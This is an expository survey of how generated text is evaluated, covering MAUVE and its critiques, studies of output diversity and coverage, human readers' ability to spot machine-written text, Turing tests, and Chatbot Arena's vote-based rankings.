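Pillutla and colleagues designed MAUVE to compare collections of text automatically, even when the decoding method gives some texts a probability of zero.

Let P be the distribution of human text and Q the distribution of generated text. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from P to Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum covers every possible text x. It is large when people often write texts that the model rarely writes, so it measures what is missing from the model's output. Swapping P and Q gives KL(Q‖P), which is large when the model often writes texts that people rarely write, such as endless loops.

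If the model can never write something that people do write, Q(x) is zero for that text and KL(P‖Q) is infinite. MAUVE avoids this by comparing both distributions with a mixture of them:

R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of human text in the mixture. R is zero only where P and Q are both zero, so KL(P‖R) and KL(Q‖R) are always finite. For example, when λ is one half, R is at least half as large as P everywhere, so KL(P‖R) can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69.

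MAUVE turns the two divergences into a point on a graph:

x = exp(−c × KL(Q‖R)) and y = exp(−c × KL(P‖R))

Each value of λ gives a different point on a curve, and MAUVE is the area under that curve. Both coordinates of a point are 1 when there is no difference and approach 0 as the divergences grow. The scaling constant c, which Pillutla and colleagues set to 5, spreads the scores out without changing the order of the curves.

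There are too many possible texts to add up a term for each one, so the researchers grouped similar texts together. They generated 5,000 passages with each method they tested and used GPT-2 to turn every passage, human or generated, into a vector. They then sorted the vectors into 500 clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm. P is the share of human passages that falls in each cluster, and Q is the same share for generated passages.

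Suppose there are only two clusters, one of news reports and one of recipes. Half of the human texts are in each, so P is (0.5, 0.5), but the model writes news 90 percent of the time, so Q is (0.9, 0.1). With λ at one half, R is (0.7, 0.3). Using natural logarithms,

KL(Q‖R) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116

KL(P‖R) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087

Multiplying by −5 and taking exponentials gives the point (0.56, 0.65). As λ moves from 1 to 0, the curve runs from (0.16, 1) through this point to (1, 0.08). The area under it is about 0.67, including the full-height strip to the left of the curve. If the model wrote equal numbers of news reports and recipes, the score would be 1, whatever the individual texts were like.

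### How well MAUVE agrees with readers

GPT-2's text scored 0.02 on MAUVE with greedy decoding, 0.88 with unrestricted sampling and 0.94 with nucleus sampling. A deliberately bad decoding method that matched human perplexity scored 0.06. Scores rose with model size, from 0.878 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.940 for the largest, and fell as passages got longer, as expected of a model whose text tends to drift off topic.

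Pillutla and colleagues then compared MAUVE with the choices of 214 crowdworkers, who saw two continuations of the same text and picked the better one. The generated continuations came from four sizes of GPT-2, each with unrestricted and nucleus sampling. The researchers turned the choices into rankings of these eight combinations and calculated how closely each statistic's ranking matched them, with a score of 1 meaning the same order.

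| Statistic | More human-like | More interesting | More sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 0.952 | 0.810 | 0.857 |
| Perplexity of generated text | 0.810 | 0.643 | 0.738 |
| Zipf coefficient | 0.833 | 0.524 | 0.690 |
| Distinct-4 | 0.738 | 0.524 | 0.595 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.524 |
| Repetition | −0.167 | −0.143 | −0.071 |

With only eight combinations to rank, a correlation of 0.952 means that MAUVE's order differed from the readers' by two swaps of neighbours. The agreement is close, but a few more swaps would have lowered the correlation to the level of the simpler statistics. Repetition did badly here probably because the test did not include greedy decoding or beam search, which often produce loops.

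Computing MAUVE also requires choosing how to group the texts. The rankings hardly changed when the number of clusters went from 100 to 5,000, or when vectors from another language model, RoBERTa, replaced GPT-2's. But *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), a longer study of the measure, reports poor results from using simple n-gram comparisons or the model's own probabilities instead of informative vectors.

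### What the clusters capture

Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, argue that MAUVE "was right for the wrong reasons". Its mathematics describes a comparison between distributions over individual texts, but in practice it compares distributions over clusters. The divergence between the text distributions is the sum of a part between clusters and a part within them:

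KL over texts = KL over clusters + KL within clusters

MAUVE does not measure the second part, so a model that had memorised one recipe and one news report would get a perfect score in the two-cluster example if it produced each one 50% of the time.

Pimentel and colleagues compared the cluster-based probabilities of generated passages with their true probabilities under GPT-2 and found a negative correlation. Simple n-gram models trained on the same small samples did much better, so the clusters are a bad approximation of the distribution over texts.

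Pimentel and colleagues tested five kinds of divergence, including MAUVE's area under the curve, on the same eight combinations of model and sampling method. All five matched human judgements more closely when computed on clusters of texts instead of individual texts. Two older divergences did slightly better than MAUVE's, which suggests that most of MAUVE's success comes from the clustering.

They then altered human texts to find out what affects the clusters. They left one set of 2,500 texts unchanged, altered another 2,500 and measured the difference between the sets. Removing every "a", "an" and "the" barely changed this difference. By every cluster-based measure they tested, these ungrammatical texts were closer to normal human writing than GPT-2's were. Cutting the texts to a third of their length had a larger effect. Shuffling all the words and removing common function words such as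 "that" and "so" each had a large effect. Attaching the first half of one text to the second half of another also increased the difference, so the clusters reflect coherence to some extent.

Pimentel and colleagues suggest that ignoring articles may even help when comparing good models, which usually get grammar right and differ more in coherence. However, ignoring articles also makes the score easy to manipulate. A developer who trained a model to maximise MAUVE could end up with text that scores well but has obvious faults.

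Other measures that compare collections of vectors also have problems. One approach estimates quality by the share of generated texts that are close to some human text, and diversity by the share of human texts close to some generated text. When *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* tested this approach, unrestricted sampling scored highest on quality and nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 scored highest on diversity, the reverse of what earlier research on the two methods would predict.

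### Many answers to the same prompt

The collections in these tests usually contain one continuation for each of thousands of prompts, so some of their variety comes from the prompts. Researchers have to give a model the same prompt many times to find out how much of the variety in ideas comes from the model itself.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, did this with questions that people had asked a chatbot. They collected 26,070 open-ended queries from WildChat, a set of recorded conversations, and published them as Infinity-Chat. About 58 percent were requests for creative content and 15 percent for brainstorming. For their main experiment, they chose 100 queries and generated 50 answers to each with every model, using nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 and a temperature of 1. They tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail.

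The researchers used a separate model to turn each answer into a vector, then calculated how similar the vectors were. In 79 percent of cases, a model's 50 answers to a query had an average similarity above 0.8. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Changing the decoding method reduced similarity only a little. With a temperature of 2 and min-p sampling, which excludes tokens much less probable than the top one, the average still exceeded 0.8 in 61 percent of cases.

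Different models also gave similar answers to one another, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models produced 1,250 answers, which formed two main groups. The larger compared time to a river and the smaller to a weaver. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases in an advertisement for phone cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared training data or training on other models' output could be responsible, but they could not check this because companies keep their training details secret.

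The experiment is strong evidence that asking several models, or one model several times, often yields less variety than a user might expect, but weaker evidence that models are less varied than people. Random pairs mostly answer different queries, so they are bound to be less similar than answers to the same query, and Jiang and colleagues say that these pairs only help readers interpret the scale. Many people would also compare time to a river, and whoever writes them, any two advertisements for slim phone cases with bold designs will have a lot in common.

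### Coverage of human answers

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, supplied the missing comparison with people. They took two separate samples of human answers to the same task and generated an equally large sample with a model. They then measured what they call coverage, the share of answers in the first human sample that had a close match in the model's sample. Replacing the model's sample with the second human sample shows how much coverage to expect from people.

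Suppose four people suggest using a rope to "lasso cattle", "lasso cows and steer", "create a swing" and "wear it as a belt". A model suggests "lasso cattle", "create a swing" and "use it as a lash". The model's first suggestion matches the first two human answers and its second matches the third, so coverage is 75 percent. None of the people suggested a lash, so two-thirds of the model's answers resemble a human one.

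As in MAUVE, a language model turned each answer into a vector. The researchers counted two answers as a match if the distance between their vectors was below a threshold based on typical distances between human answers. They tested five models with 7 to 32 billion weights on three tasks: listing uses for a rope, naming ten words as different from one another as possible, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction.

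| Task | Models, temperature 0.3 | Models, temperature 1.0 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 20.8% | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Ten unrelated words | 22.0% | 55.2% | 89.4% |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 39.9% | 53.4% | 88.5% |

At the higher temperature, the models covered a little over half of what an equal number of human answers covered. Each model added to a combined sample increased coverage by less than the one before, and the combined sample still covered less than the human one. But on average, 94 to 98 percent of the models' answers resembled some human answer, compared with 90 to 93 percent of the answers in the second human sample. In MAUVE's terms, the models' errors were mostly omissions of things that people would write.

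The gap was largest for unusual answers. In the fan fiction, the human passages that the best-performing model matched tended to mention familiar characters and places from the books and contain more dialogue. Sentence fragments and characters from outside the series were more common in the passages it did not match.

The size of the gap depends on the threshold. On the rope task, the models' coverage was 21 percent of the human level with a strict threshold and 60 percent with a loose one, and it stayed below the human level at every threshold the researchers tried. They also had two people and two language models judge 600 pairs of answers. On the rope task, the judges found 77 percent of the matched pairs clearly similar, compared with 23 percent of the pairs the threshold rejected. Matches in the fan fiction were much looser, and only 32 percent clearly described similar events.

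The fan fiction comparison is also less fair than the others. The models wrote complete stories of 200 to 250 words from a short prompt, while the human texts were excerpts of that length from an online archive. An excerpt can start or end abruptly, which makes it look different from a complete story in ways unrelated to imagination. The rope task doesn't have this problem, but its prompt asked the models for "feasible" uses, which may have discouraged unusual ideas. The results for all three tasks agree, so models of this size probably do cover less than people. Larger models could do better, though Yang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the bigger models in their test.

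### Is text that resembles human writing better?

The headline-generation experiment by Hashimoto and colleagues suggests that a set of generated texts can resemble human writing more closely even when more of the individual texts are bad. Readers found the headlines generated at the lower temperature more convincing, so that setting is better for someone who needs one good headline. The higher temperature produced more bad headlines but came closer to the range that people write, so a newspaper that needs a thousand headlines might prefer it.

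Measures of different qualities also conflict. In *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation*, Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) examined more than 1.8 million continuations of news, encyclopedia and book passages, generated by 354 combinations of model and decoding setting (six models with 59 settings each). The researchers scored each continuation for diversity, perplexity and coherence (how predictable the text was to another language model, given the prompt). They left out MAUVE because it scores collections rather than individual texts. For most pairs of combinations, the measures conflicted or favoured neither. Even among four of the top-ranked combinations, the most representative result was that none beat another on all three measures.

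They also combined the three measures into a single score, Q\*Text, which penalises extreme values, and tuned its settings to agree with human ratings. On a passage about the career of a military officer named Headlam, the human continuation scored 87.33 and GPT-2's scored 86.69. GPT-2's continuation listed a series of posts for Headlam in the United States Army and Air Forces. None of the three measures tests factual accuracy, so whether he had held those posts did not affect the score.

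*Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* (Garcés Arias, 2026) compared MAUVE with human ratings more directly. Each of its 50 prompts, taken from news and encyclopedia articles, had one human continuation and five by Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, each using a different decoding method. One of these methods, contrastive search, chooses likely tokens but penalises those that resemble the text so far. Two people rated the overall quality of every text from 1 to 5.

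| Source of text | MAUVE | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.321 | 2.42 |
| Beam search | 0.101 | 2.00 |
| Contrastive search | 0.092 | 2.30 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 0.052 | 2.54 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.023 | 2.69 |
| People | | 3.26 |

Nucleus sampling had the lowest MAUVE score of the five methods but the highest score from the raters. Beam search came second on MAUVE and last with the raters. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.7, almost the opposite of what Pillutla and colleagues found. However, this comparison ranked only five methods and used only 50 texts per method instead of 5,000. Fifty texts are very few for estimating a distribution. The result shows that MAUVE can be misleading on small samples, but it doesn't overturn the earlier finding. Even the human texts averaged only 3.26. Hashimoto and colleagues note that researchers could use text by experts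 as the target instead of ordinary human writing.

Garcés Arias also tested whether comparing individual texts with human ones helps predict their ratings. One method tracked how a text's diversity changed from beginning to end and compared the pattern with those of 50 human texts. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.536. Measuring only the diversity of the finished text, without any human comparison, gave 0.511. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the study found no clear benefit from the more complicated method. Neither correlation is very high, perhaps partly because the two raters often disagreed.

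## Human readers judging passages

Researchers often check automatic measures such as MAUVE against the choices of human readers, which makes those readers the gold standard. This works only if the readers pay attention and judge what the researcher wants to know. Studies since 2020 have found that hurried, untrained readers often do neither, while some experienced readers do far better. Most studies use one of four designs:

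| Design | What the reader does | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Scores a passage, often from 1 to 5, for qualities such as grammar or coherence | An average score for each quality |
| Authorship guess | Decides whether a person or a model wrote the passage | Accuracy, which is about 50 percent for guessing |
| Boundary task | Picks the sentence where a model took over from a human writer | Distance from the true boundary |
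| Error annotation | Marks each faulty stretch of text and names the fault | Share of the text with each kind of fault |

Rating scales and error annotation measure how good a passage is, while authorship guesses and boundary tasks measure whether readers can tell that a model wrote it.

### The GPT-3 news-article test

In 2020 the GPT-3 researchers tested whether ordinary Americans could recognise news articles written by their model. They took 25 headlines and subtitles from newser.com and had models of several sizes write an article of about 200 words for each. Around 80 people per model then took a quiz in which each headline came with either the real article or a generated one. Participants could answer that a person or a machine was "more likely" or "very likely" the author, or that they did not know. The researchers excluded the "don't know" answers when calculating accuracy.

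To check that readers were paying attention, the study also included deliberately bad articles, generated by a small model that was not given the headlines and sampled words more randomly.

| Source of the generated articles | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model | 86% | 83–90% |
| GPT-3, 125 million weights | 76% | 72–80% |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% |
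| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 52% | 49–54% |

Accuracy was 61, 68 and 62 percent for the three model sizes between the smallest and 2.7 billion parameters, so the decline was uneven. The confidence interval for the full model includes 50 percent, so participants may have been guessing. With articles of about 500 words, accuracy was again 52 percent for the full model, and it was 88 percent for the bad one.

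Because people caught the bad articles, inattention can't explain the whole result. But detection rates for individual articles varied widely around the average. Only 12 percent of readers identified GPT-3's report of a split in the United Methodist Church as machine-written, while 61 percent identified a rambling one about the actor Joaquin Phoenix and his tuxedo. The test also did not measure whether the articles were factually accurate. GPT-3 had no access to the facts behind the headlines, and readers had no easy way to notice what it had invented.

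### Untrained readers and short training

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, extended the test to stories and recipes as well as local news. They recruited 780 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read five passages of a little over 100 words, some written by people and the rest by one model, either GPT-2 or GPT-3. Accuracy was 57.9 percent for people who saw GPT-2's text and 49.9 percent for those who saw GPT-3's. It fell most for stories, from 62 to 48 percent.

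Readers asked whether a person or GPT-3 had written each passage answered "human" about two-thirds of the time, although people had written only half of the passages. They recognised little more than a third of GPT-3's passages as machine-written.

Clark and colleagues analysed 150 of these readers' explanations. Nearly half of the points concerned form, such as spelling or style, and only a quarter concerned meaning. Readers cited formality, clarity and spelling mistakes both as evidence that a person wrote a passage and as evidence that a machine did. Many underestimated the model, including one who decided that a person must have written GPT-3's story about a pirate because a machine would not understand the pirate's wish to be at home with his wife and son.

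The researchers then gave 1,170 new readers one of three short trainings. Written instructions to look for repetition and factual mistakes instead of grammar raised accuracy to 52 percent. Three practice passages, each followed by the answer and an explanation, raised it to 55 percent. Practice on three pairs of human and generated passages raised it to 53 percent. Only the gain from single practice passages was statistically significant, and it was not significant for stories, news or recipes individually. After training on single passages, half of the points in readers' explanations concerned meaning, twice the earlier share, but their accuracy was still low.

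When two models both score 50 percent with such readers, the test cannot rank them. The score also does not show that their text is equivalent to human writing, because a more careful reader might still find differences.

### Crowdworkers and teachers

Rating scales have similar problems. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) surveyed 45 papers that had used Mechanical Turk workers to judge stories, puns and other open-ended text. The papers usually had three workers rate each text on a five-point scale. Thirty-two papers did not report what qualifications the workers needed, 35 did not report what the workers were paid, and 14 did not report how many raters they used.

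Karpinska and colleagues applied the usual design to 200 story prompts from Reddit. Raters scored the grammar, coherence, relevance and likability of stories of up to 150 words, written by Reddit users or by GPT-2 fine-tuned on Reddit stories. Crowdworkers who saw one story at a time gave both kinds similar average scores, but English teachers could tell them apart. Crowdworkers rated the human stories significantly higher when they saw a human and a generated story side by side, so their score for a single story means little without another story for comparison.

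The researchers also had three groups of crowdworkers rate the same human-written stories on three different days. Average coherence was 4.11, 3.92 and 4.05, and average relevance was 3.71, 3.71 and 3.46. If a researcher tested one model on the first day and another on the third, their scores might differ by a quarter of a point even if the models were equally good.

Raters on the same day often disagreed as well. A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

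α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. For grammar, which should be the least subjective of the four qualities, alpha was 0.21, −0.03 and 0.18 on the three days. In the study by Clark and colleagues, alpha was close to 0 for GPT-3's text.

Paying raters per story encourages them to rush. Karpinska and colleagues paid $0.20 a story, so a rater who spends 90 seconds on each earns about $8 an hour, and one who spends 13 seconds earns about $55. One worker's median time was 13 seconds, which is too short to read a story and judge four qualities. Mechanical Turk recorded an average of 360 seconds for this worker, because people can accept many tasks at once and do them one by one. When the researchers removed everyone with a median time below 40 seconds, they lost about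 42 percent of the ratings.

Careful readers also find the work hard. The teachers spent significantly longer on generated stories than on human ones and agreed less about them, perhaps because it takes effort to work out what an incoherent story means. Experts also cost more, so researchers tend to use few of them. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a survey which found that 39 percent of papers used one to five evaluators, so few that one person's taste could change the result.

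Crowd ratings are a poor absolute scale. They are more useful for side-by-side comparisons that include human-written text, if researchers check how long the workers spent reading.

### Finding the boundary

*Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) turned the boundary task into a game called RoFT. The player sees the human-written opening of a news article, story, recipe or presidential speech, then up to nine more sentences, one at a time. At some point a model, usually GPT-2, may take over. The player stops at the first sentence that seems generated. The player earns five points for stopping at the exact boundary, one point fewer for each sentence of delay, and nothing for stopping too early. If the model took over at sentence 5, a player who stops at sentence 7 earns three points.

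Students on a university course in artificial intelligence found the exact boundary 23.4 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing, and averaged 2.08 points a round. In some rounds the text switched to an unrelated human news article. The researchers expected players to spot this easily, but the average was still only 2.75 points. Some players must have been inattentive or found the game itself difficult, so not all of their mistakes are evidence that GPT-2's text was convincing.

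Recipes were easier to judge than stories or news because players could check them for contradictions. If a step uses cream that isn't in the ingredient list, a model probably wrote that step.

Some students received course credit for half an hour of play, whatever their score. Others received credit in proportion to their points, along with a detailed guide to spotting generated text. Only the second group improved with practice, but because they had both the guide and the incentive, the experiment cannot separate their effects. The first group's scores did not fall over time, so there was little sign of fatigue.

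But some students found they could earn points without reading by always choosing the last sentence. If the boundary is equally likely to fall after any sentence, this earns an average of 1.5 points a round, compared with 1.31 from guessing. Dugan and colleagues kept only 21,646 of 42,165 answers after removing players who exploited the rules and balancing the positions of the boundary. Studies that reward readers for points need scoring rules that make reading the easiest way to earn them.

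### Marking errors one by one

Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, asked crowdworkers to look for particular faults. Their method, Scarecrow, has ten categories. Eight are errors, including self-contradiction, bad arithmetic and violations of common sense, such as a dress made at a spa. The other two cover technical jargon and claims a reader would have to look up. For each fault, the worker highlights the smallest stretch of text that contains it, chooses a category, rates its severity from 1 to 3 and writes an explanation.

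Dou and colleagues paid each worker $40 to take a training course with a test and accepted those who scored at least 90 out of 100. They then paid these workers $3.50 for each paragraph of news text they annotated. The workers produced about 13,000 annotations of 1,300 paragraphs and marked more than 41,000 faults.

With the same sampling settings for every model, GPT-3 made fewer factual and common-sense errors than GPT-2 and was incoherent less often, but it still did worse than people on all three counts. It was no better than the largest GPT-2 at grammar, arithmetic or keeping to the prompt. Workers also marked faults in human articles, which had the most jargon and the most claims that a reader would need to look up. Without human articles for comparison, a researcher could easily mistake the rate at which workers normally mark faults for a weakness of the model.

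The decoding method again made a large difference. GPT-3 with greedy decoding made more errors than the largest GPT-2, but when Dou and colleagues added a penalty for reusing words, its text had as few marked errors as human writing. Workers could mark a false statement as an error only if they knew or could work out that it was false, so this result does not show that the articles were as reliable as a journalist's.

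This is the best evidence that crowdworkers can usefully judge fluent text. It required paid training, an entrance test and questions about specific faults, none of which was usual in the papers that Karpinska and colleagues surveyed.

### Readers who know what to look for

Experience using language models can help readers recognize generated text more than brief training does. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to judge whether 60 articles were human-written or generated. Half came from American publications, and GPT-4o wrote the rest from the same titles and subtitles. The four freelancers who did not use language models for writing did little better than guessing. They flagged 56.7 percent of the generated articles and about 52 percent of the human ones, though their average confidence was 4 out of 5. The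 other five, who often used models for writing or editing, flagged 92.7 percent of the generated articles and only about 4 percent of the human ones.

These five then read 240 more articles. The generated half came from GPT-4o with paraphrasing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1-pro with and without instructions to sound human. Over all 300 articles, the majority vote of the five was wrong once.

Inexperienced readers treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign that a machine had written the passage. Experienced readers knew which words models overused at the time, such as "crucial" and "testament", and noticed formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. They also knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than models do.

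Individual experts were less dependable than the group. One caught at least 86 percent of the generated articles in each of the first three sets, but only 17 percent of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of those it wrote to sound human. Russell and colleagues attribute this to the reader's relying too much on signs of informality. Five readers are too few to show how common such skill is, and their knowledge could go out of date as models change. They were also expensive, at $865 per reader for the 300 articles.

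*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a review of 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, found that only 2 of 24 estimates of how accurately people identify AI-generated text were clearly above chance. One was 66 percent, from 576 people reading Hungarian stories. The other came from a small study of online conversations, in which accuracy was 85 percent for people who knew that their partner might be a chatbot and 52 percent for those who did not. Most people outside a laboratory get no such warning, so ordinary tests may overstate how often they would notice AI-generated text.

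The count of 2 in 24 probably understates what skilled readers can do. Ramos based the margins of error on the number of readers, not the number of texts they judged, and several studies had fewer than ten readers. Two people who assessed applications to a physical therapy course identified generated statements with 97 and 99 percent accuracy, but by Ramos's method even a perfect score from two readers would not count as clearly above chance.

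Language models now far outperform untrained readers. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 attributed 971 of 973 texts to the right lab.

### Turing tests

Readers judging a finished passage can't question its author, but interrogators in the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 can question the people and machines they are judging. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had 284 students and online workers take turns as interrogators. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Interrogators who could not tell would choose the machine half the time.

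| Machine | Instructions | Chosen as the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Adopt a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Adopt a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Minimal | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21% |

The persona was an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. In a later experiment with 15-minute conversations, interrogators chose GPT-5 with this persona 59 percent of the time, Llama 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent.

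Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human 73 percent of the time. They chose whichever partner better fitted their idea of a person, so the result cannot mean that GPT-4.5 was more human than the people it was compared with. GPT-4.5 was given a persona prompt, which doubled its score, while the real people had no instructions to play a character. The test therefore measured the prompt as well as the model.

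The figures also depend on whether interrogators can compare two partners. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people took GPT-4o for a person 77 percent of the time when it had a persona and they spoke to only one partner. When GPT-4o had minimal instructions and was compared with a real person, it was taken for the person 21 percent of the time. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed the time limit, and only one participant mistook the model for the person. But they tested the older GPT-4, so the extra time may not explain the result.

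In Jones and Bergen's experiments, frequent chatbot users were no better than other interrogators at identifying the person. This seems to conflict with the findings of Russell and colleagues, but the tasks were quite different. An article of several hundred words gives an experienced reader structure and vocabulary to examine, while a few short messages in slang probably contain fewer clues. Using a chatbot often also differs from regularly editing its prose.

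### Passing as human and writing well

Flaws in a text can make it seem human. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Among the reasons interrogators gave, a witness's lack of knowledge was one of the best predictors of a correct verdict. A developer could try to raise a model's score on this test by making it ruder and more ignorant, which would make it a worse assistant.

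Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) found the reverse in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, which compared models with expert writers. The writers had trained in leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. They and three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. The researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of these authors, one author at a time. Twenty-eight readers with MFA training and 516 others with a college education compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one generated, without knowing which was which. They chose the better written excerpt and the one closer to the author's style.

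| Readers chose the model's text for | MFA readers, prompted model | Other readers, prompted model | MFA readers, fine-tuned model | Other readers, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of writing | 27% | 57% | 58% | 70% |
| Closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% | 74% | 80% |

(The percentages for prompted models are approximate conversions of the odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues reported.)

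A detector, a program that estimates whether a model wrote a text, flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts. General readers still preferred these excerpts to the experts' work for quality, but MFA readers strongly disagreed. The MFA readers liked an excerpt less when the detector rated it more likely to be a model's work, a pattern the researchers attribute partly to clichés. After the model was fine-tuned, the detector flagged only 3 percent of its excerpts, and both groups preferred its writing to the experts'.

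The two groups of readers differed as sharply in how much they agreed among themselves as in what they preferred. Agreement on the quality of the prompted excerpts was 0.41 among MFA readers and 0.08 among the others, on a scale similar to Krippendorff's. Low agreement is a serious problem when a question has a correct answer, such as who wrote a passage, but on questions of taste, attentive readers may like different things. An average over 516 people can still be a good estimate of what such readers prefer, but it is a poor guide to which of two particular excerpts is better. No single group can be the gold standard for literary quality, because the ranking depends on whether the text is for novelists or the general public.

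Comparisons of human and AI writing need to hide who wrote each passage. The University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) describes research in which people judged AI-assisted creative writing less authentic and less enjoyable even when the content was identical.

Researchers can also ask whether a text is useful instead of whether a person or a model wrote it, as Clark and colleagues recommend. For *TuringAdvice* (2020), crowdworkers read a recent request for advice on Reddit and judged whether a model's reply or a person's was more helpful. Three workers judged each pair of replies, and they earned at least $15 an hour.

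Short passages limit what any of these comparisons can show about literature. In a New York Times quiz, readers struggled to tell passages by writers such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula K. Le Guin from passages by Claude Opus 4.5. The writer Ben Mauk objected that literature does not work one paragraph at a time, SmarterX reported. The critic Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, called the quiz "a deeply defective experiment", but accepted that most people would have trouble identifying well-prompted AI writing and would probably prefer it. Chakrabarty and colleagues used longer excerpts, but these were still too short to test whether a model can develop a plot over thousands of words. The researchers thought no model could yet do this on its own.

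## Preference votes and language models as judges

Readers may agree on which of two texts is better even if they can't agree on what deserves a 4 out of 5. Since 2023, the public website Chatbot Arena has collected millions of such choices and used them to rank language models. Votes take time to collect, so researchers increasingly use a language model to choose instead. Human voters and model judges both tend to favour long answers, and model judges agree with people much more often on some questions than on others.

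### How votes become a ranking

The obvious way to rank models is by the share of votes each one wins, but a model that faced only weak opponents would look too good. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, corrects for this. It gives each competitor a score and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

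R_A and R_B are the two scores, and 400 is a convention from chess ratings. If A scores 1,300 and B scores 1,200, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, the probability is 1/1.56, or 0.64. A model with a 100-point lead should therefore win 64 percent of the votes that pick a winner. With a 400-point lead, its odds are ten to one, so it should win 91 percent.

A program adjusts the scores until the votes that people cast are as probable as possible under the formula. The scores also predict results for pairs of models that nobody has compared. If A beats B in 64 percent of votes and B beats C in 64 percent, A's score is 200 points above C's, which predicts that A would beat C in 76 percent of votes. That prediction can be wrong, because voters might prefer A to B for its humour, B to C for its accuracy and C to A for its brevity. A single score per model cannot represent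 such a cycle.

Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 500 points to every model's score would not change any prediction. A high score therefore means that voters liked a model's answers more than the alternatives, not that they found the answers good.

### Chatbot Arena

The research group LMSYS opened Chatbot Arena in spring 2023. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they chose paired comparisons because it is hard to get a large crowd to apply the same grading standard. A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

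By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, and 77 percent of the conversations were in English. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) reported more than 3 million votes, and the site, now called Arena, reported more than 5 million in May 2026. The prompts cover whatever visitors want to ask that day, so a developer cannot prepare for a fixed list of questions. But nobody selected the visitors to represent the public, and some vote far more than others.

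The operators also publish a margin of error for each score. In the method Chiang and colleagues describe, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose margins lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place.

The "both are bad" button gives some information about absolute quality, but its meaning has shifted. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall. Among 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat.

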